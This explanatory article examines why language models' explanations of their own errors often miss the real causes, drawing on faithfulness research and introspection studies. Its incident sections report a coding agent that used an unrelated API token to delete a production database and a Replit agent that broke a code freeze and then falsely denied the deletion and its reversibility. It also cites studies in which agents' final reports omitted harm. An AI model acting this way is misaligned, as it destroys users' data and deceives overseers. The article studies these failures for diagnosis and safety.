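# After-the-fact explanations of language model errors, and why the real causes are hard to find

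## Errors, causes and stated reasons

Large language models are programs that produce text, and they sometimes make errors, such as giving a false date in a summary, miscounting a total or issuing a command that the user had forbidden. Explanations for these errors are easy to get. The model will write one on request, a second model will write one from the transcript, and an engineer who reads the log will usually arrive at one too. These explanations may not identify what caused the error. Machine learning researchers have developed ways to test whether they do, partly by borrowing from 1970s psychology.

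An error here is an output or action that is wrong by some stated standard. A stated reason is any explanation in words of why a model produced an output, no matter who wrote it or when.

### How a model writes, and when a reason appears

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the model predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The prediction gives each possible token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An error's rate is the share of repeated runs in which it occurs. While processing each token, the network computes a large set of numbers called activations.

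A model produces an explanation through the same loop as any other text, and the explanation's position in the sequence matters. A model may write out reasoning before its answer, a practice known as chain of thought. It then generates the answer from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, though it need not. A model may also explain itself afterwards, on request. The answer is then already in the text that the model is continuing, so an account that fits the answer is the natural continuation whether or not it is true. Researchers call such an account a post-hoc rationalisation if it was made to fit the answer and does not report what produced it. Finally, a model may give a reason after someone has pointed out the error, as when an agent has deleted a database and its user demands to know why. The input then also includes the complaint and often the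 user's own theory of what went wrong.

Whether a model changes an earlier answer can depend on whose answer it appears to be. In experiments for *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it and it was labeled as their own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The models then changed their answers 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

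### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

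People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample, and the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

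In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for written reasoning to be faithful. Each step must affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation changes nothing. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on a factor the text omits. The text must also disclose all the critical causes, though not every internal operation. They would like the reasoning to be logically sound but do not strictly require it, since a model can itself reason badly. A faithful account of a wrong answer will therefore often be a bad argument, because it reports the bad reasoning that produced the answer.

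"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" includes an example in which the answer is correct. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used ordinary addition features and something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as schoolchildren do. That method is correct, but the description leaves out half of what the network did.

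A successful repair can mislead in the same way. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune compilers, where the relevant causes are mostly hidden, and found that effective actions were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. When models tuned the settings of machine-learning systems, where more of the causes are visible, correct explanations were more common by 30 points. Two domains are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a fix can work even when the diagnosis that came with it is wrong.

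### The human precedent

People also give reasons for their choices that miss the real causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make them name "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, but students explained choosing Tide by the brand's fame or by what their mothers bought. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from shared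 theories about what usually causes what. In a third study, people read a job applicant's file, rated her and reported what had influenced their ratings. Their reports correlated at 0.77 to 0.99 with the guesses of outsiders who had not read the file, and both groups were accurate only about the ratings of her intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore held that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess. Critics later disputed the statistics of the job-applicant study. Nisbett and Wilson granted that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that their results do not show that people can never report accurately.

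The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but it cannot show that any one shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that can show this for individuals. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), and in no more than 26% on the most generous count. Raters who did not know which trials were swapped found the reasons given for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some of those reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had, so they cannot have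 been about the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, which suggests that some trace of the real choice survived. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. The effect also occurs with text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the choices of 50 people comparing AI-written answers, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

### What a model can draw on when it explains itself

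Wu also ran a version on fifteen language models. Each model picked the better of two responses, and Wu then told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false remark in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 called response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after being told that A was its choice. Wu then repeated the test with the first reply cut down to a bare label. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been catching the false remark by comparing it with its own written reasoning. Six models caught nearly every false remark in both tests, probably by rereading the two responses. A model can make either kind of check without access to its original computation.

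A model can write a good explanation without observing its own workings, mainly because its training text is full of people giving reasons. It can produce the sort of reason that usually goes with that kind of output, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that generating an explanation is simply another execution of the model, and that the explanation cannot possibly reflect the execution that produced the original output if the model no longer has access to information about it.

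Within one conversation, some information about how the model produced an answer remains accessible. For each token, the network computes numbers called keys and values, which the software stores in the KV cache for later tokens to read. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that the software can reuse them because the internal states of past tokens do not change when later tokens arrive. An explanation that follows an answer can therefore draw on activations from when the model wrote the answer. If someone pastes only the answer into a new conversation, or gives the transcript to a different model, those activations are gone and only the text is left.

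Experiments confirm that models sometimes use this route. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply. When asked about it on the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model called the word intentional. Its account therefore depended on the earlier activations as well as on the text. The account was also false, like the reasons Johansson's participants gave for choices they had not made. The best models in the study detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time, and the paper describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

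Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the stored activations more strictly. They added a concept only while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was processing a fixed first turn, removed it, and asked on the second turn whether anyone had planted something. When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, against 0.2% with nothing planted. After the model was given a document explaining how it might access its own internal states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises a known objection to such yes-or-no tests, that tampering with activations may just push a model towards "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no such push on plain factual questions, but a shift of up to 25.8 points on questions that confused the model. The model could also often identify which of nine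 concepts they had planted, which is better evidence because a general leaning towards "yes" would not produce that result.

Stored activations cannot contain a record of a choice that the model never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options, but no choice took place. Every run had the same transcript and so the same internal state, and later answers about the "secret" were spread over all ten options. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Many errors are similar. If a model assigns 60% to the right token and 40% to a wrong one, a random draw decides between them. The 40% probability has a cause, but only the draw explains why this run went wrong and the last one did not.

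### Testing a cause by changing it

That is why researchers who test stated reasons work with error rates. They change one suspected cause, sample again, and measure the difference:

effect = error rate with the original prompt − error rate with the edited prompt

In an invented example, a user pastes in a long email thread and asks for the date of a meeting. The model gives a wrong date in 16 of 20 samples. When asked why, it writes that a line about time zones was misleading. The user deletes that line and samples again, then restores it and deletes an older quoted message that proposed a different day.

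| Prompt | Errors in 20 samples | Error rate | Effect | 95% range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 80% | | |
| Time-zone line deleted | 15 | 75% | 5 points | −21 to +30 points |
| Older message deleted | 3 | 15% | 65 points | +35 to +80 points |

The older message has a large effect. If deleting it made no difference, a gap this wide in either direction would occur by chance about once in 11,000 such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). The message does not account for every error, since 3 of 20 samples still go wrong without it.

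The 5-point gap for the time-zone line is not evidence of an effect, because two batches of 20 from the same prompt, with a true error rate of 80%, will commonly differ by 10 points or more. The line could still have a sizeable effect, since the range in the last column still includes one. To detect a true fall from 80% to 75% with reasonable reliability, the user would need about 1,100 samples of each prompt. The experiment does show that the time-zone line, the stated reason, is not the main cause while the older message is in place.

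Published studies with small samples cope by leaving out intermediate effects, so they miss moderate causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which traced a coding error by editing the prompt, counts an edit as effective if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by at most 15. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which uses only ten samples per prompt, applies cut-offs of 50 and 10 points to part of its data.

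An edit can also change more than intended. Deleting the older message removes a competing date, but it also shortens the prompt and moves the right date nearer the top, and only further edits could show which of these changes mattered. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such confounded edits. They also do not treat the written explanations from their own experiments as ground truth, and score only the measured changes. Those changes show which features of a prompt an error depends on, but not how the network turns those features into a wrong answer.

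### Why diagnosis stays hard

Many different causes can produce the same output. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that the same pattern of risky bets by a person may come from risk aversion, fear of loss, selective attention, noise or a mixture of these. Similarly, a wrong date in a model's email summary does not by itself show what caused the error.

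Causes also interact. If the thread had contained two old messages with the same wrong date, each enough to mislead the model, deleting either one alone would not have changed the error rate. A careless tester would conclude that neither message caused the error. Jacovi and Goldberg found that methods which score each part of an input separately assume that the parts contribute independently. The two researchers decline to endorse that assumption.

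Some errors do not recur when someone tries to reproduce them. An error that occurs once in 200 samples on average will be missing from about nine in ten batches of 20, and an agent's mistake in a live system may have depended on files and timings that nobody can restore. Other outputs recur too erratically to explain. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the prompt.

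A failure on one prompt does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 versions of their question, and the Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 50.1%, which is chance, to 84%. An explanatory document improved this model's accuracy but lowered that of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

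## An agent that deleted a database and explained itself

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those businesses depended on. When the founder asked the agent why, it wrote a long admission of fault.

### The deletion and the recovery

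The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, the separate environment where a company tries out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the production database. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the recent backups were deleted along with the data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

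PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But the newer data had survived, because Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer got everything back. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says the restoration took about an hour, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says two days. The two figures are probably measured from different starting points.

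The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane's post, written on Saturday, 25 April, places it "yesterday afternoon". Many reports give the date of the post instead. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that date was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* has the right date.

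### What the confession contains

Crane published the agent's reply in full and called it "the agent on the record, in writing". The reply is an explanation that a model generated after a complaint, and it contains three kinds of statement that need different checks.

Some sentences in the agent's explanation report events: it deleted a volume, nobody had asked it to, and it had not read Railway's documentation first. The session log is enough to verify all of these, including what the agent did not do, because looking something up leaves a record. Checking is worthwhile because agents often misreport what they did. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real incidents and ran current models in them. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. *When an AI agent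 makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested smaller models, which failed to give a usable account at least a fifth of the time after doing damage, usually because they had used up their allotted turns. Nobody had accused these agents of anything when they wrote their reports.

The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. Crane found the quotations consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. Quoting them required no self-knowledge, because a model can copy rules from its input. The second rule does not literally cover the deletion, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code and the agent deleted a volume at a hosting company. In its explanation, the agent applied the rule anyway, calling the deletion "far worse than a force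 push". Many people would agree that the rule's intent covers the deletion, but that does not show that the model treated the rule as applicable before it acted.

Only the remaining sentences, which explain why the agent acted, need a causal test. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had chosen to delete the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch. Both claims are plausible, but a second model that had read the same transcript could probably have written them too. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command would be somewhat better evidence if it mentioned staging, but Crane's post includes the command and the confession without the steps that led up to them. Determining whether such an act was a mistake or intended would require separate tests.

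Two other accounts gave reasons for the deletion, neither based on an experiment. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributed the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task".

### The founder's list of causes

Crane put more weight on the systems around the model. The token could delete volumes although he had made it for web domains, the interface deleted data without asking for confirmation, and the backups were stored on the same volume as the data. The confession lists none of these as a cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, similarly attributes agent failures in general to a model's behaviour combined with its credentials, tools and delegated authority.

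Causes of this sort are easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the nine-second story is self-reported, but that the permissions fault can be tested directly, since anyone with such a token can see what it gives access to. Railway's account confirms that the token had access to the whole account and that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. It also corrects Crane on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, though he concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Crane had also concluded that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that the command made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backups.

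### What a replay would have to show

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a causal claim and test it. They rebuild the situation offline with invented data, then run agents in it with and without the blamed cause, which they call the hazard, keeping everything else the same. The hazard's effect is the difference between the two harm rates.

A program measures harm from the final state of the files and tables, without using the agent's own report. Across 108 such replays, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

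One replay concerns an incident in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted the production database. The report attributed the deletion to a database that development work shared with the live site. In the replay, an agent fixes a bug, and running the tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further runs.

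Wang and colleagues build each control so that no behaviour, however reckless, can cause the harm, so the zero in the control is guaranteed by design. The rate with the hazard present is more informative, because it shows that ordinary work on the task runs into the hazard. The comparison is evidence that the shared database was a cause of the data loss, but it does not explain why an agent under a code freeze ran the command.

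A replay of the PocketOS incident would have the same limit. If the token were restricted to domain settings, the deletion would fail whatever the agent attempted, and separate backups would change only how much damage a deletion did. A tester would therefore have to count attempted deletions as well as lost data. A confirmation step would test the agent more directly, because the agent might confirm the deletion itself. So Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone.

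To test the agent's own reasons, the tester would have to change what the agent reads. If the cause was a wrong guess about staging, adding a line to the tool output with the information that the volume serves production and that deleting it destroys live data should sharply reduce the attempts to delete it, while adding a neutral line of the same length should not. If the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch, removing the mismatch should mostly stop the attempts.

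Wang and colleagues ran comparisons of the first sort on the replays that each model failed most often, between seven and eleven per model.

| Change to the replay | Sessions with harm, range over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |

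Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, 1 session in 40. Telling the agents what was about to happen helped far more than repeating the rule. Nobody can tell without the replay whether PocketOS was similar, but if it was, a confession listing broken rules would have pointed an engineer to the weaker fix, repeating the rule.

Such a replay might also fail to produce a deletion. Twelve of the 108 replays never reproduced the harm, and seven of those involved destructive or cloud operations whose reports included the command but little of the session before it. Crane's post also includes little of the session before the deletion. Even 30 replays without a deletion would be consistent with a true deletion rate as high as about 11%.

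*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses PocketOS as an example of what insurers need after a loss. It recommends that companies keep the model version, settings, prompt, context and tool calls, so that an outsider can establish what happened without relying on anyone's "memory or narrative". With such a record, a tester could look for the cause by restarting the session just before the harmful command, changing one thing and letting the same model choose again, although the right step is hard to find in a long session. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 208 harmful sessions from their replays, and in 118 of them at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more.

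### Claims that need no experiment, and one that got some

After the Replit deletion, Lemkin asked the agent about restoring the data. It replied that a rollback was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that the agent had also denied the deletion. Both statements were about facts outside the model, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed the one about rollback.

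A worse failure occurred in August 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, returned from a temporary suspension and gave conflicting reasons for it when users asked. The decision to suspend Grok was made outside the model, so the model's computation held no trace of the reason. Anyone who compared the answers could at least see that they conflicted.

A month earlier, xAI had investigated a different incident by experiment. On 8 July 2025, Grok produced a run of offensive posts, remembered for the name "MechaHitler". A statement that Willison (2025) reproduced describes "multiple ablations and experiments" on the chatbot's instructions. An ablation removes part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. xAI found three instructions responsible: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering,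 and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI's experiments are much better evidence than an explanation on request, but the statement gives no error rates. It also doesn't specify whether xAI removed the lines one at a time, so a reader cannot tell whether each line mattered or only the combination. The statement includes an explanation of how the lines worked, for instance by leading Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, but removing lines cannot establish this. The statement appeared on Grok's own account, like the explanations in August, but unlike them it was based on experiments.

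### Explanations requested after an error is pointed out

A model will often explain an error that it never made. The blog AI Weirdness describes telling ChatGPT, in a new conversation, that it had once recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for having relied too much on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It may have been joking in return, but it also apologised for bad advice on when to plant radishes, which it had never given, and explained that the timing was better suited to tomatoes or beans. These few chosen exchanges do not show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can give a specific, sensible explanation for an error that did not occur.

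Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, collected explanations of real errors on a larger scale. Three students, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, had handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee used this set because the style of the answers suggests the wrong ages. The youngest writer's answer is formal and hedged, while the oldest writer's is about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the three answers to the three writers and state their confidence. Random matching would get a third of them right on average.

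In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true labels in the same conversation and asked the model what had led to its original choices. Some sessions had used a plain prompt, some had introduced the answers as coming from a community-college biology final, and some had reminded the model that writers adapt their style to their audience. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the plain prompt, and the last column covers all three versions.

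| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Lee searched the explanations for phrases that blamed the text or the setup, and found them in only 4 of the 603 sessions. The search used fixed word patterns that no human raters checked, so it may have missed some. Still, the low count is odd because the text was partly to blame. The youngest writer's style was misleading, and Lee used it for that reason. The PocketOS confession also contains plenty of self-blame but doesn't mention the token's permissions.

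DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, but also the least accurate and the most confident. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and more than half mentioned stereotyping. Part of the contrast with the best models arises because Lee also asked for explanations after correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 had few errors to explain. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4, yet it mentioned stereotyping in only 2 explanations. How much a model criticizes itself seems to depend more on its writing style than on the quality of its judgments.

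The study cannot show whether self-criticism leads to correction, because every session started afresh and a diagnosis in one could not affect the next. Lee does not claim that the models failed to learn. One test, which Lee did not run, would be to continue the conversation after the reveal and present the same answers in a new order. A model could pass that test by copying the labels it had just seen, so it would be better to use new answers by other writers.

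The reminder about audience is the closest thing to a test of the diagnosis, because it warns against inferring age from writing style. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, while DeepSeek V4's went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's explanation that it was stereotyping may have been accurate, but the obvious remedy did not visibly help. The study used three short texts on one topic and had no human readers for comparison, so it cannot show how common these patterns are.

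### Using a confession anyway

A confession can still give an investigation a quick list of possible causes to start from. A model that has the transcript and has learned from many accounts of similar accidents can make good guesses about what went wrong. The PocketOS confession suggests two experiments worth running, one on the agent's information about staging and one on the credential mismatch. But it omits every system fault that Crane found, so investigators would need to add causes from other sources.

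How the user asks probably matters too. Lemkin had the Replit agent write an apology letter to Replit's support team, and Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. An engineer who wants hypotheses could instead ask which parts of the session, if changed, might have prevented the command. The answers would still be guesses, but the engineer could test each one by changing that part in a replay.

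## Explanations written to fit a wrong answer

The PocketOS agent wrote its confession after the deletion, so its account had to fit an act it could no longer change. A model can face the same constraint within a single reply. If it opens with a wrong "yes", the rest of the reply must either support that answer or retract it, and models have usually supported it.

### A wrong first word

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 on each of three topics. Some asked whether a number was prime, and every number was prime. Others asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and no senator had done both. The rest listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

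GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" in 96% of its replies and GPT-3.5 in 98%. After a wrong answer, both models always tried to justify it, often with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model about its false claims in a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and they call this pattern hallucination snowballing because one early error leads the model to make others that it would otherwise avoid.

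| Topic | Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised later | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The GPT-3.5 average is slightly too high because they give that model's result on senators as 68.6%, while their counts, 98 of 153, give the 64.1% in the table. The version published a year later (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added Llama 2 70B, which recognised 94%.

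If a model rejects its own earlier claim in a new session, it probably had the knowledge to avoid the claim and made it because of the answer it had already given. This reading fits some rows of the table better than others. GPT-3.5 recognised only about a third of its false factors as false, so many of them may have been ordinary arithmetic mistakes. A model that tended to answer "no" would also appear to recognise its errors, because the claims were false. GPT-4 had wrongly answered "no" to three-quarters of the prime questions, so such a tendency could explain both those errors and its later rejection of the false factors. It cannot explain the flight results, where the original error was a "yes".

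Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong first word to too little computation. A network can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, and testing whether a large number is prime or tracing a route can take more. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%. But that edit both gives the model more tokens to work with and moves the reasoning ahead of the answer. To measure the effect of committing to an answer alone, a tester could write the first word of the reply and compare what the model adds after "yes" with what it adds after "no".

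Snowballing continued even when the models reasoned before answering. GPT-4 made 58 errors, and in 55 of them it identified its own claim as false when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then based its route on the invented one.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they don't have to commit to an answer in their first word. They still make false claims, and in their case a false claim can cause the wrong answer. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), researchers asked such models whether the points of a network could be coloured with a limited set of colours so that no two linked points matched. Some of the wrong "impossible" answers relied on links the models had invented, and would have been right if those links had existed.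 An explanation that cites an invented link may therefore be faithful. But finding such a link in the reasoning does not prove that it caused the error, since many responses contained invented links and did not end in a false "impossible".

A model can also settle on an answer early in its reasoning and spend the rest supporting it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which guessed that a man had received an honour "maybe in 2005" and then made up supporting details. On a set of short factual questions, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But high effort produces longer reasoning, and if it was more than about 2.7 times as long, the wrong answer appeared no sooner in absolute terms. Neither study repeated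 the questions about primes, senators and flights, so neither gives a current figure to compare with GPT-4's.

### Working back from a supplied answer

Experimenters can also choose the wrong answer themselves. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of students' errors for testing tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a maths problem, its correct answer and a wrong answer, and told it to write the work of a confident seventh-grade student who makes one plausible mistake that leads naturally to that wrong answer.

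In one problem, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of the remainder at the last, which leaves her with five. The model worked backwards and correctly reached 18, but its target was 36. It then wrote "Wait, that's not right" and gave 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, although that calculation also comes to 18. The model had swapped the order of the multiplication and division and written the target after the equals sign. In another problem, it correctly found that a package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 to reach its target of 4, although there is no 6 in the problem.

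Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". They had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, grade 26,584 of the solutions for realism, and it gave 23.8% of them the lowest mark. Incoherent arithmetic also gets that mark, so the figure doesn't measure fudging alone. The filters also missed some fudges. One solution they kept works out correctly that a driver must average 90 mph, then gives the target answer of 60 on the grounds that he had driven at 60 earlier.

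The grader gave 67.3% of the solutions full marks for realism. Ikram and colleagues then hid each solution's final answer and had a small model finish the calculation. The model had been trained to continue students' work without correcting it, but it reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the solutions. It probably caused some of these failures, because it had reproduced only 70.2% of the wrong answers in an earlier trial. Still, at least 24% of all the solutions got full marks but did not lead the model to the answer they were meant to explain.

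Failing this test can count against an explanation, but passing it does not show the explanation is true. Of the questions that still had solutions after all the filtering, 52.6% had at least two that reached the same wrong answer through different mistakes.

Capable models often failed to reach a wrong answer they had not been shown. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 flawed work with the ending removed and told it to preserve every mistake. It reached the correct answer 70.4% of the time and the intended wrong answer only 21.6% of the time. The flawed reasoning alone was usually not enough to lead that model to the wrong answer, whereas Sonnet 4, which had been shown the wrong answer, wrote a false equation to reach it.

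Models often explain correct answers badly too. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) tested models on questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers first checked which questions a model could answer alone. They then gave it the correct answer, asked why it was correct, and compared its explanation with reference reasoning step by step. Explanations often failed to match the reference, even for questions the model had answered correctly alone. They left out key facts, contained faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving models the supporting evidence helped substantially on one set of questions, but less consistently on another.

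An explanation that differs from the reference is not always wrong, because a question may have more than one valid line of reasoning. The comparison also measures whether an explanation is sound, not whether it faithfully describes how the model got its answer. When the researchers supply the answer, the faithful explanation would be that the model took it from the prompt.

Developers use these explanations as training data, so bad ones can spread to other models. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* proposes having the model build a skeleton of the reasoning before writing the full text from it. In the paper's experiments, this reduced how much the visible answer influenced the explanation.

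### Citations attached to a finished answer

A citation is also a stated reason, because it indicates that a claim came from a particular document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader who checks the page will find nothing wrong.

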